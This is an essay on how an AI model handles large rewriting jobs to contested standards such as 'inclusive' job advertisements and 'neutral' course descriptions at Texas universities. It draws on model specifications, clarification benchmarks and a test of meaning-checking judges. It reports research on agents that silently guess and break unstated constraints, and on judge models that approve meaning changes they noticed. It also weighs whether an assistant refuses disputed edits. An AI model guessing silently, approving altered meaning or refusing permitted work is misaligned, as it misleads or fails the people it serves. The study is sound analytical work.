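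The disagreement about the standard also has to be reasonable. Suppose an employer thought an inclusive advertisement was one that hid the night shifts to avoid putting anyone off. Hardly any informed person would accept this conception, and applicants would have good reason to object. The assistant therefore has to judge which conceptions are reasonable, which gives it back some of the authority that the argument took away. It can limit that authority by accepting any conception that informed people hold and that doesn't involve deceiving readers.

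OpenAI has defended something like the premise about mandates. It writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. An employer's choice covers 400 advertisements, and a competitor can choose differently, while a developer's choice would cover every employer that used the model. That difference matters even if applicants gave the employer no mandate either. The premise therefore depends more on the danger of one party deciding for everyone than on employers choosing wisely. It gives less support to an authority that sets a standard for a dozen universities at once, since people who dislike that standard have fewer alternatives.

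### When the institution supplies only a word

The argument for deferring to the employer is weakest when an employer asks for "inclusive" text and says nothing more. The assistant can't apply the employer's conception if the employer hasn't formed one. It can try to predict what the employer would say if asked, or it can use its own default and claim to be deferring to the employer. The edited advertisements might look the same in both cases.

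The Model Spec of 29 October 2026 is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says that a model that follows instructions only literally fails where people most need its abilities, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, without treating its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". For example, an assistant might predict that the employer would keep "decisive" after learning about the emergency shutdowns. Under this guidance, it could raise the point but shouldn't present the prediction as the employer's policy.

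According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can also explicitly ask the model to adopt a perspective under the new Spec, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. For example, an assistant shouldn't add a statement about social justice to an engineering advertisement just because the company's website suggests that its managers would approve. But the rule doesn't determine what "inclusive" means, because the employer has explicitly asked for some perspective on inclusion without saying which.

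Sometimes the employer leaves the conception open on purpose, like Dworkin's parent. The employer then lends the assistant the authority to interpret the word, and must be able to take it back. An employer that never learns which conception the assistant applied can't do that. It also can't properly answer for the edits, so the argument's opening premise fails too. The assistant therefore has to tell the employer how it interpreted the word, whether or not it stops to ask a question.

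### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

When an institution states a conception, both companies generally want their models to follow it. In the new Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the approach. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has an example of how much a developer can control. A developer tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the approved answer begins "No." The commentary acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction.

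If a developer can have the model argue one side of that dispute, an employer can presumably have it apply a contested list of words. But where people expect objectivity, as in ChatGPT itself, the 2025 edition forbids the model to let third-party customisation introduce biases that stop users from forming informed opinions. These documents describe intended rather than measured behaviour. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's concession that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

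Anthropic's constitution for Claude reaches a similar position through different reasoning. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, January 2026) describes the constitution as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list of rules. The constitution compares an operator, a business that deploys Claude, to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an operator's unusual or restrictive instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, but should give less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm increases. An employer's instruction to remove "competitive" from its own advertisements would easily pass this test.

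Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be even-handed, like a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people with deeply different views. By default, Claude should use neutral terms rather than loaded ones. It should be reticent mainly where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is unclear, which is close to the definition of a contested standard. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of making the world less diverse.

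These aims fit together when institutions define the standard themselves, because a model that follows both a hospital's definition and a bank's preserves the difference between them. The aims conflict when neither institution has given a definition, because if Claude uses the same default for both, it obeys two operators but makes their language more alike. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* credits the constitution with concrete tools, including a ranking of priorities, but notes that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules. Claude can't tell from a principle against flattening diversity which meaning of "inclusive" to use for the hospital.

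### The case for the best-supported conception

Perhaps the assistant should apply the best-supported conception, even if the employer prefers another. Professionals often work this way. An architect whose client wants a "safe" staircase won't accept that looking sturdy is enough to make it safe. Some conceptions of "inclusive" also seem worse than others to almost everyone, such as one that only counts certain words and so allows "young team".

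Removing masculine adjectives seems to have little effect on applications, which strengthens the case. If an employer chose a word list to get more women to apply, an assistant that applies the list without comment serves the employer badly. Supporters of this view could add that deference isn't neutral either, because it gives the decision to whoever ordered the editing.

The comparison with the architect fails because people largely agree about what a safe staircase has to prevent, but not about what an inclusive advertisement has to achieve. Counting applicants can't settle that disagreement. In practice, one developer's model would also judge what is "best supported", so any error would reach all of that developer's customers.

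The view is more convincing about advice than about edits. An assistant can tell the employer that the list probably won't bring in more women, then apply the list if the employer still wants it. The 2025 Model Spec recommends this kind of conduct and compares the model to a conscientious employee who may politely push back but respects the user's final decision.

### The case for declining disputed edits

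Other people would prefer the assistant to leave disputed edits alone. Their best argument is that it makes it easier for institutions to impose a standard on unwilling writers. A university that wanted hundreds of course descriptions rewritten used to need many people, who could argue, delay or do the work badly. Their reluctance limited what administrators could impose, and an assistant that produces a rewrite in seconds removes much of that limit.

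Anthropic's constitution says that illegitimate seizures of power have usually required the cooperation of many people, and that Claude should think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help. Revising a course catalogue is far less serious than a coup, but the same reasoning applies to lesser abuses.

An assistant that refuses to edit also takes a side, because it leaves the existing wording in place. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI describes a refusal to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda" because it endorses the status quo. Much the same is true of refusing to edit.

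A policy of refusal would also be hard to apply consistently. An assistant that refused every disputed edit would be useless for this work, and one that refused only the edits its developer disliked would introduce the partisanship the policy was meant to prevent. Refusing makes more sense for a narrower group of edits, such as those that would make a text false or unlawful, whichever side wants them.

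### What authors and readers can claim

The hiring managers wrote the 400 advertisements as part of their jobs and didn't sign them, so their main claim to a say in the rewriting comes from what they know about the positions. The employer can overrule a manager who likes the word "competitive", but it has no good reason to ignore one who says that the engineer will supervise five people.

Authors have a stronger claim to set the standard when readers will take the words as theirs. Suppose a town council had an assistant rewrite a residents' letter about the High Street in neutral language, then published it on the council website under the residents' name. The council would be attributing to them an opinion they hadn't expressed, and its authority over its website wouldn't entitle it to do that. It could still summarise the letter in its own name.

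Readers are entitled to accurate text, but not to text that follows their preferred conception of the standard, since they disagree with one another about that too. The 55-year-old engineer and a recent graduate may want different things from the phrase "young team", but neither wants a false statement about the job. Readers can't give the model instructions, but the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives them some protection. By default, the model should not mislead third parties and should consider their plausible preferences when interpreting an instruction.

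### Course descriptions in Texas

In September 2025, a lesson on gender identity at Texas A&M University caused a conservative outcry. The university fired the professor, and its president resigned. The regents of the 12-university A&M system called for an audit of every course so that "what happened this week will not be repeated", according to FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression. Officials said that the course's content had not matched its catalogue description, and that an audit would ensure students knew what they were signing up for. A new state law had also given regents, whom the governor appoints, more authority over curricula.

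Internal records obtained by The Texas Tribune show that the system's staff began by using OpenAI's services to search syllabi and course descriptions. On 25 September Korry Castillo, the system's chief strategy officer, asked the tool how many courses at one regional university discussed feminism. She got a different number each time she rephrased the question. Castillo told colleagues that either the tool was learning from her earlier queries or they needed to "fine tune our requests". Another official warned of "an inherent risk of inaccuracy" that training probably couldn't eliminate.

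The counts could vary because "discuss feminism" doesn't specify how much of a course must be about feminism. One course may assign a single chapter by a feminist historian, while another spends a whole term on feminist theory. Two human readers could easily return different totals unless someone told them whether to count both. The variation doesn't require the stronger explanation that Emily Bender, a computational linguist, gave the Tribune, which was that such AI systems only predict likely words and that their output isn't based on reason or understanding.

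In November, Vice Chancellor James Hallmark told the regents that the review would use "consistent, evidence-based criteria", but a count that changes with the phrasing of the question doesn't meet that description. The system's spokesman, Chris Bryan, said that staff were testing whether prompts gave accurate and repeatable results, and that people would make all decisions about courses. But Castillo had told colleagues that she would share search terms in person or by phone instead of by email, and the system did not give the Tribune its list. Professors hadn't seen the criteria, so they could hardly contest them.

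Texas A&M University (2026) later announced that it had canceled six courses, or 0.11% of those on offer, after reviewing about 5,400 syllabi at its main campus. This suggests that few courses failed outright, but it doesn't show how many professors changed a course to avoid failing. At the separate Texas Tech system, KSAT reports that a board committee recommended changes to fewer than 60 courses, but another 299 had been "proactively modified" before reaching it.

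Texas State University went further and suggested that faculty use AI to do the rewriting. In October 2025, administrators flagged 280 courses for review. The university's *Institutional Curricular Review Process* (2025) lists 107 courses from an audit that looked mainly at the spring schedule, 63 more that were in the catalogue but not offered that spring, and 110 general education courses added as a group. The total is therefore not a count of courses with biased wording. The courses singled out in the College of Liberal Arts included Social Inequality and, more surprisingly, Chinese-English Translation. A spokesman declined to say how the university had flagged courses or who had written its expectations about neutrality.

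The university gave faculty guidance on what "neutral" meant. In a guide, administrators told them to remove language that signalled advocacy, such as "decolonizing", "dismantling", "liberation" and "challenging". They also discouraged learning outcomes that required students to hold a belief, such as "value diversity". According to the University Star, the student newspaper, the guide's stated aim was "not absolute neutrality but professional restraint" in using the institution's authority to advance contested positions. The university also gave faculty a prompt to paste into a chatbot with their course materials, with instructions to find "advocacy, prescriptive conclusions, affective outcomes or ideological commitments" and write three alternative versions without them.

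Three versions let a professor choose the wording, but all of them apply the university's conception. The prompt could also flag much that nobody considers political. A nursing course that teaches students to wash their hands between patients reaches a prescriptive conclusion, and one that aims to develop compassion has an affective outcome. The word "challenging" might simply describe a hard calculus course.

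Rewriting a course title can change the facts it conveys. Administrators suggested that a title like "Combating Racism in Healthcare" could become something like "Race and Public Health in America". If the course trains future clinicians to reduce unequal treatment, "combating" describes what it teaches. The new title drops that word, changes the subject from healthcare to public health, and adds a country. Officials said they wanted titles to inform students better, but a student who relied on this one would know less about the course.

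Texas State's administrators also had reasonable aims. Their process document calls for titles and descriptions that are current and reflect the approved content, particularly for older courses. Michael Hurley, a lawyer for FIRE, told The University Star that much of the guidance was good, including its advice not to grade students on whether they agree with the instructor. He worried that officials might use the review against "disfavored ideas". Governor Greg Abbott had given some grounds for that concern by writing that Texas was targeting professors "who push leftist ideologies".

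Faculty objected mostly to who was deciding. Aimee Villarreal, an anthropologist who leads the campus chapter of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), said faculty normally drive curriculum changes over a longer period. Courier Texas (2025) reports that the chapter called the review "top-down" and "politically motivated", and asked the system to explain its educational justification in writing. The process included faculty teams with expertise in each subject, but their proposals needed approval from the department chair, the dean and three officials in the provost's office. A course that failed to meet expectations would not appear in the next catalogue. Villarreal thought this pressure may have pushed some colleagues toward the AI assistant.

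Clearer definitions did not end the dispute elsewhere. In spring 2026, Texas Tech's chancellor barred most introductory courses from assigning materials "centered on" or including sexual orientation or gender identity. The memo defined both terms. A work "includes" these themes even if they are only secondary background. An assistant could apply that rule more easily than "neutral". But in July, faculty groups asked a federal court to block Texas Tech's restrictions, alleging that they are discriminatory, improperly vague and a violation of free speech, according to ABC13 Houston's *Faculty groups sue to block Texas Tech rules limiting instruction on race* (2026). The system rejects these allegations. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Professors Sue Texas A&M System Over Limits on Teaching Race, Gender* (2026) reports that four professors and a national faculty group brought a similar case against the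 A&M system in August.

Under the argument for deference, Texas State has some authority, because it publishes the catalogue and supplied a fairly definite conception of the standard. It has less authority than the employer had over its advertisements, because the university wouldn't say who wrote the standard, the people with the relevant knowledge objected to it, and a changed learning outcome affects what a professor has to teach.

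### A symmetry test

Many people who would want an assistant to make job advertisements inclusive would object to its work on the review at Texas State, and many supporters of that review would object to the advertisements. One test that can help separate principle from partisanship is whether the assistant would behave the same way if only the political direction of the requested standard changed.

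An assistant should accept both "make this inclusive" and "remove advocacy" as instructions. Suppose an employer asks an assistant to add "We particularly welcome applications from women" to 400 job advertisements, and a year later asks it to delete the sentence as advocacy. The employer is responsible for the text both times, and informed people disagree about both edits. If the assistant adds the sentence without comment but lectures the employer before deleting it, the assistant is favouring one side. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec supports treating the two requests alike in its section on fairness, which calls for the same reasoning and standards across similar situations.

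The test also applies within a single job. Texas State's prompt is general, so an assistant that follows it should flag "students will appreciate the benefits of free markets" as readily as "students will value diversity". But the listed words, such as "decolonizing" and "liberation", come mostly from the political left. If administrators wanted to remove only left-wing commitments, they would have to ask for that openly. The new Model Spec's rule against inferring a perspective would stop the model from guessing that they meant this.

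A developer could run the test by giving a model the same few hundred texts under paired instructions and comparing the numbers of refusals, warnings and unnecessary changes. The numbers wouldn't have to match, because one set of texts might contain more advocacy, but an unexplained gap between texts with equally strong wording would be a bad sign.

Some differences can justify unequal treatment if people can describe them without mentioning which side likes the standard. In Texas, the most important difference is that authors are being coerced. A professor may lose a course for keeping the word "dismantling", and the same concern would apply if a university dropped every course whose description lacked a commitment to diversity. Not every order is coercive in a way that matters. Hiring managers can't refuse their employer's edits either, but they never had the independent authority over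 job advertisements that professors usually have over what they teach.

Coercion isn't always a reason to refuse. At Texas State, a professor with a deadline pasted the prompt into the chatbot. If the assistant refused, the professor would still have to rewrite the description, with less time to do it. Helping while keeping the description accurate seems better for both the professor and the students. If administrators instead asked the assistant to rewrite hundreds of descriptions over their authors' objections, the case for declining would be much stronger. An assistant may be unable to tell these situations apart, because the prompt could look the same in both.

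Accuracy can also justify treating two texts differently. The instruction "remove advocacy" may be harmless in an advertisement where "we are passionate about change" tells applicants nothing, but it could make the description of a course that teaches advocacy inaccurate. Who gives the instruction matters too, because a public university may be limiting academic freedom, while a private employer restricting its own advertisements is not. Hurley told The University Star that the legality of the Texas State review could depend on how strictly officials enforced it and how much it affected classroom discussion.

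### Standards set by law

The law settles some questions regardless of how the institution understands the standard. OpenAI's 2025 edition places rules against breaking the law at its highest level of authority, so users and developers can't override them. Mowshowitz finds that the 2026 edition emphasizes these rules more. Neither company wants its model to act as a police officer, but an assistant can decline to write an unlawful sentence without reporting anyone.

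In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job notices that indicate a preference based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, except where religion, sex or national origin is a genuine occupational qualification. In an advertisement for "a salesman under 30", the word "salesman" would risk violating Title VII, and "under 30" would risk violating the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over. The regulation on job notices under that act lists "young" as an example of a term that violates it unless an exception applies.

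This makes "young team" in the engineer's sentence a legal risk, though the outcome is uncertain because "young" describes the team and not the applicant.

These rules don't make clear whether "competitive" indicates a preference for men, or always make clear whether an employer may explicitly encourage a particular group to apply. The age regulation allows notices that favour older applicants, so welcoming people over 50 is fairly safe. But Title VII protects men as well as women, and lawyers can disagree about whether "we particularly welcome applications from women" expresses a preference or merely invites more people to apply. An employer could adopt a reasonable conception of inclusion and still need legal advice about a sentence written to reflect it.

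The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 goes further by requiring employers to make job titles and vacancy notices gender-neutral. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law. Poland's requirement for job notices took effect early, on 24 December 2025. The Dutch government announced in 2025 that it would miss the deadline and aim for January 2027. A private employer's duties normally come from national law, so a company that advertises in both countries may face the requirement in Poland before the Netherlands.

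The directive doesn't define "gender-neutral" for vacancy notices. In a German advertisement for a developer, one employer might think "Entwickler" with a note welcoming all genders is enough, while another might insist on "Entwickler:in". The narrowest reading covers only job titles and other words that refer to one sex. A broader one could cover gender-coded words such as "competitive", although the directive doesn't list any. National legislation, official guidance or a court ruling may eventually settle which reading applies. Where that hasn't happened, an employer that tells an assistant to "comply with the directive" has again named a standard without saying how to interpret it.

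## How an assistant should carry out a large rewriting job

An employer that asks for 400 "more inclusive" advertisements will get 400 advertisements back even if the assistant misunderstood the request. A good procedure reveals misunderstandings while they are easy to correct. It also has to take much less time than editing by hand, or the employer has no reason to use an assistant.

### Stating the conception and editing a pilot

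Before editing, the assistant should tell the employer which meaning of "inclusive" it plans to use and name the main alternative. For these advertisements, it could plan to remove requirements the job doesn't need, and offer to remove all gender-coded words instead. The employer can check each edit under the first plan against the facts of the job, but may still choose the second.

This step takes the employer a minute of reading. An employer with no settled view may accept whatever the assistant proposes. The assistant can make this less likely by showing the engineer's sentence edited both ways, because people can often tell which of two sentences they want before they can define "inclusive".

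The assistant should then edit about 20 advertisements as a pilot and stop so the employer can correct them. It should choose advertisements that cover the different kinds of job and the most common disputed words, since it would learn nothing about how to handle "lead" from payroll jobs alone. The corrected edits also serve as examples for the rest of the batch, and models tend to follow examples better than one-line requests. At five minutes per advertisement, the review takes about an hour and 40 minutes.

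### Asking or assuming

Models mostly guess when an instruction leaves something out. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave three research agents (systems that search for sources and write long reports) questions with details removed, such as a time period or a technical term. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. Their citations were about as reliable as with the complete questions, but their answers met the users' needs less well. An assistant rewriting a batch of advertisements could fail in the same way, by producing fluent, true sentences that follow a standard the employer never intended.

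In three of the four conditions, the answers of agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than those of agents that noticed no gaps, perhaps because the agents that stated one noticed only the gaps that were hardest to fill. But the main reason to state an assumption is to let someone read and correct it, and nobody in the experiment did. An assistant should therefore state its conception of the standard before it does most of the editing, when a correction requires little rework.

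A vague word in an instruction, such as "inclusive", may be more dangerous than a missing one. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long office and programming tasks or replaced them with vague phrases. Vague phrases such as "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas missing details sometimes prompted them to ask.

Unstated limits cause a different problem, because an assistant can finish the job while breaking them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four software set-ups on 48 tasks, making the goal, the context or the constraints unclear. Unclear constraints reduced the share of tasks finished by only 2.1 percentage points, but they reduced the share of runs that respected the constraints by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that the agents' own requests for clarification would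 not have prevented most of these violations. Part of the fall in compliance comes from the test's design, which enforced some rules that nobody had told the agents. An employer can also fail to state a rule, assuming that any editor would leave the duties alone. The assistant can make up for this by proposing limits itself, such as not changing duties, pay, hours, qualifications or legal statements.

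Asking the user questions helps, but asking more doesn't always help more. On 100 tasks that required software tools, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but being able to ask raised both models' success rates by 32 percentage points. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a coding agent. The agent solved as many problems with the small model's questions as with GPT-5's, although the small model asked an average of 3.0 per problem and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Beyond a certain point, extra questions often brought no improvement or made the results worse, because some answers were irrelevant or unusable.

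Questions also interrupt users, delay the work and wear out their patience. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was waiting to answer, and in others that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The model asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy one 124. Asking the busy user still brought about two-thirds of the benefit, measured by progress on the tasks. An employer with 400 advertisements is probably closer to the busy user.

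To choose its questions, the assistant can estimate how much each answer would change. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values a question by how far the answer shifts the model's beliefs toward what the user actually wants. By that measure, a question is worthless if every likely answer would leave those beliefs where they were. Pu and colleagues used a simpler score to decide which details to remove from their test tasks:

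priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Criticality and guessability are each 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is high if the task would fail without the detail, and guessability is high if the agent could work it out from the context. For a batch, the assistant can multiply this score by the number of edits that depend on the answer. Suppose "competitive" appears in 180 advertisements, the choice matters moderately (0.5), and the assistant can't guess the employer's view (0). The question scores 180 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 90. The same question about "rockstar", which appears once, scores 0.5, so the assistant should make its own choice and record it. Asking whether to add a sentence welcoming particular groups would score 200, since it affects all 400 advertisements.

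The person must also be able to answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that answerable questions tended to be about things a user could observe, while unanswerable ones were often about a program's inner workings. The human resources office can say whether it wants a welcoming sentence, but it may not know whether an engineer will supervise anyone. The assistant should ask the hiring manager that as a yes-or-no question. It should not combine the question with others, since the most common fault Pu and colleagues found was packing several questions into one.

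These results may overstate how much asking questions helps when a standard is contested. The researchers mostly simulated users with models that could look up a correct answer, and Pu and colleagues deliberately left out requests with several valid readings. An employer may have no answer to look up and may have to form a view while replying, so it needs examples from the pilot to react to.

An employer also can't count on getting good questions just by telling the assistant to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Models also differ widely in how often they ask. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Claude Haiku asked the user something in 38% to 45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Another model asked about three times as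 often in one program as in another, possibly because the first program gave it an explicit way to ask. An employer that builds its own bulk-editing software should give the assistant an explicit way to ask questions.

### Small edits and words to leave alone

Once it has the answers, the assistant can edit the remaining 380 advertisements. It should produce a list of replacements for ordinary software to apply, and record the old words, the new words and the reason for each. It should also change as little as possible, even though being told to do this made GPT-4 miss more of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed.

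If the employer changes its mind later, the assistant should start again from the original advertisements. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* found that models' errors were sparse but severe, and that they compounded over repeated edits. Starting again takes some computing time, but it keeps mistakes from one round out of the source text for the next.

The assistant should set a phrase aside for a person to decide if changing it could alter what the employee will do, who may apply, or what the employer has legally promised. Examples are "lead", "must hold a driving licence" and "permanent contract". Normally the original wording stays until someone answers. But if an advertisement asks for "a salesman under 30", publishing it unchanged could be unlawful, so the assistant should recommend holding back the whole advertisement. If 40 of the 400 advertisements need a manager's answer,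 at three minutes each, that takes two hours of managers' time and probably several days of waiting.

The assistant will also notice faults unrelated to inclusion, such as a closing date that has already passed. Askell and colleagues give a similar example, in which a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug. Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. The assistant should include the expired date in the report, since only the employer knows the new one.

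### Whether a model can check the meaning

A second model could compare every edited advertisement with its original and reject any edit that changed the meaning. In November 2026, Kaliutau tested how reliable such checks are by planting one small change of meaning in each of 80 short passages of explanatory prose. Forty of the changes affected how possible or necessary something was, 29 how often or how widely it held, and 11 how precise it was. For example, a mineral sample with "roughly" 1.5 percent water became one with "exactly" 1.5 percent. A sample with 1.49 percent would fit the original claim but contradict the new one.

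Four models judged each change in three conditions. In the bare condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the rewrite condition, a model reworded everything around the altered sentence but had to copy that sentence exactly. In the checklist condition, the judges saw the same rewrites, with instructions to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and to reject any change in certainty. A false approval is a judgment that an altered passage preserved the original meaning. The table gives false approvals out of the valid judgments.

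| Judge | Bare change | Surrounding prose rewritten | Rewritten, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with valid judgments in both conditions, rewriting the surrounding prose raised the rate of false approvals by amounts ranging from 23 percentage points for GLM to 60 for DeepSeek. The checklist then lowered the rate by amounts ranging from 24 points for GLM to 76 for DeepSeek. No judge approved a change made on its own but rejected it in a rewritten passage.

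Some judges seem to have noticed the change and approved it anyway. In one case, "often" became "always" in the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the edit when it saw the change alone, but approved the rewritten passage and called the change minor. With the checklist, it rejected the passage and cited the change of frequency.

This suggests that the basic instruction was too vague. Judges had to decide whether a passage "preserves the meaning" of the source, and they could reasonably take that to mean the main point. The checklist defined the phrase more strictly, so it may have helped partly by showing judges what counted as a failure. An employer can get the same benefit by listing what a rewritten advertisement must keep, starting with duties, pay, hours and qualifications.

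The experiment has several limits. One model wrote all the rewrites, and one annotator chose the planted changes, picking clear ones. The rewrites also contained other changes, which may have shifted the meaning in 20 of the 24 rewrites reviewed, so a judge using the checklist may have rejected some passages because of those changes instead of the planted one. Of the 960 planned judgments, 36 were missing, and only three of the eight comparisons met the standards Kaliutau had set in advance for completeness and for the control passages. However, all eight results would have the same direction whatever the missing judgments had been.

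For an employer, the most important gap is that Kaliutau didn't measure how often the checklist rejects a good rewrite. GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77 harmless control passages, even though they differed from the source only in a heading. A strict checker could therefore send many acceptable advertisements back to a person. The results also don't measure how often real edits alter meaning, because every test passage contained a planted change.

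The results still support using a checklist, which adds one paragraph to the instructions. They also give another reason to keep edits small, since three of the four judges caught most or all of the bare changes, and a list of replacements shows the checker each edit in nearly that form. Gemma still missed 34 of the 76 bare changes, so the employer should test the checker before relying on it by planting a few errors, such as changing "usually finishes by six" to "always finishes by six".

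### What a random sample can catch

People should check a random sample as well. If a fault affects a share p of the documents, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of documents have a fault, a random sample of 20 has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing it, and a sample of 60 has about a 5% chance. For a batch of only 400, the chances are slightly lower, at about 35% and 4%. At four minutes per advertisement, checking 20 takes 80 minutes and checking 60 takes four hours. The pilot can't replace this sample, because the assistant chose its 20 advertisements for variety and someone has already corrected them.

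The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault whenever it appears. A reviewer who spots it only half the time has about a 22% chance (0.975⁶⁰) of missing it throughout the sample of 60. A recruiter, for example, may see nothing wrong with "join a team" in an advertisement for a supervisor. Each hiring manager should therefore check the sampled advertisements for their own jobs, which also divides the four hours among many people.

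Sampling is poor at finding rare faults, and models' worst editing errors tend to be rare. If four of the 400 advertisements contain a fault, a sample of 60 will miss all four about half the time. Software can do better when the type of error can be specified in advance. It can search the whole batch for any edit that touches a number, a job title, a licence or a word such as "must" or "may", and flag every match for a person to review. When a sample turns up a fault, the assistant should search all 400 advertisements for the same replacement instead of correcting only the sampled copy.

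### Measuring drift across the batch

A checker and a sample may both fail to show that the advertisements have become more alike. But the employer has the originals, so software can compare them all with the rewrites in a few minutes.

The comparison should cover both the average and the spread. Suppose the advertisements' average sentence length was 20 words before editing, with a standard deviation of 5, and 19.5 words afterwards, with a standard deviation of 4. The average has hardly changed, but the variance has fallen by 36%, from 25 to 16. In the simple model of homogenisation, that would mean each text had moved a fifth of the way toward the assistant's default. Software can make the same comparison for adjectives, contractions or any other feature it can count.

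To check for drift in wording, the software can count how many advertisements contain each word or short phrase before and after the rewrite, and list the largest increases. If "collaborative" has gone from 20 advertisements to 210, the employer has found a model default that nobody chose. The report should show the effects of approved replacements separately, because if the employer approved removing "competitive", its disappearance isn't drift.

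A third measure shows how much of each advertisement survived. Kaliutau used it to describe the reworded passages:

overlap = 2M / (L₁ + L₂)

M is the number of words that match in order between the two versions, and L₁ and L₂ are the versions' lengths in words. Changing the engineer's sentence to "You are a decisive engineer who will lead a new team and support our customers" keeps 14 words in order. The original has 16 words and the new version has 15, so the overlap is 2 × 14/(16 + 15), or 0.90. "You are an engineer who will join a friendly team and help our customers succeed" keeps only ten, so its overlap is 0.65. The median overlap in Kaliutau's rewritten passages was 0.19, excluding the protected sentence. The advertisements with the lowest overlap are worth having a person check, but a rewrite with high overlap can still change the meaning. Changing only "lead" to "join" would remove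 the engineer's duty to lead the team, yet the overlap would be 0.94.

### Reporting what changed

The assistant's report should disclose which conception the assistant applied, what it changed and why, and what it left undecided, so that the instructing party can correct any of it. This differs from lecturing, which is telling the party what it ought to value when it hasn't asked, though both can concern the same subject. If an employer said it wanted to bring in more women, "Removing these words may not bring in more women" is disclosure, because the employer might then choose a different edit. "Every employer has a duty to challenge bias" is lecturing, because the employer has nothing to decide in response. Askell and colleagues list moralising among the things people commonly see as disrespectful.

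A good note for this batch might read:

> I took "inclusive" to mean that an advertisement should ask only for what the job needs, and made 1,140 changes to that end. The main alternative was to remove every gender-coded word, which would also have cut "decisive" where the job requires it. In 40 advertisements I left a duty or legal term unchanged because I couldn't tell what was accurate, and the attached list names the manager to ask. The attached log shows every change with its reason, and you can reverse any of them.

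A bad one might read:

> I've made your job advertisements more inclusive and welcoming. Biased language does harm, and I'd encourage you to reflect on whether your culture matches these values. I removed problematic wording throughout and improved the flow.

In the bad note, the assistant claims success without defining it. The employer can't tell from "problematic" which conception the assistant applied, from "throughout" how many edits it made, or from "improved the flow" where it made changes that nobody requested. The note also leaves out that 40 advertisements need an answer.

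The good note takes less than a minute to read, and anyone who wants more detail can check the log. An employer may not want even the note. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec moved its principle about controlling and communicating side effects to a level that users can override. If the same idea applies to unrequested edits, an assistant could skip the report only if the employer explicitly said so.

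### When nobody can answer

Some employers will run the job overnight or send advertisements to the assistant through software that no one is watching, and the assistant may not know whether anyone is there. Askell and colleagues say that wrongly assuming no one is present is riskier than wrongly assuming someone is, so the assistant should normally ask its most important question even if it doubts that anyone will see it.

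If no reply comes, the worst choice is to stop without explanation, which *Coding Agents Are Guessing* calls a silent failure because the agent has neither done the task nor asked for what it needs. The assistant can instead make the edits that almost no informed person would oppose, apply its stated conception of the standard to disputed words such as "competitive", and leave duties and legal terms unchanged. It should save the result as a draft, with the note at the top so that the next person to open the file sees it.

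Disclosing edits in a log doesn't help if the software publishes the advertisements automatically and nobody reads the log, so the assistant should then leave disputed words unchanged too. Applicants who read a false job description overnight may never see the corrected one. An employer that wanted a thorough rewrite will be disappointed, but it has already accepted the existing wording and can order the other edits the next morning.

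### Whether the checks cancel the savings

An employer could fairly object that it used an assistant to avoid this sort of work. The table adds up the time people would spend on the 400 advertisements, using the invented figures above and two more guesses for reading and replying.

| Work for people | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the proposed conception and answer three questions | 20 minutes |
| Review 20 pilot advertisements | 1 hour 40 minutes |
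| Settle duties and legal terms in 40 advertisements | 2 hours |
| Check a random sample of 60 | 4 hours |
| Read the report and the drift figures | 30 minutes |
| Total | 8 hours 30 minutes |

If a person needed 15 minutes to edit one advertisement well, editing all 400 would take 100 hours. The procedure would take less than 10 hours. Reviewing a dozen changes in every advertisement would take 20 hours, partly because there would be more changes to review.

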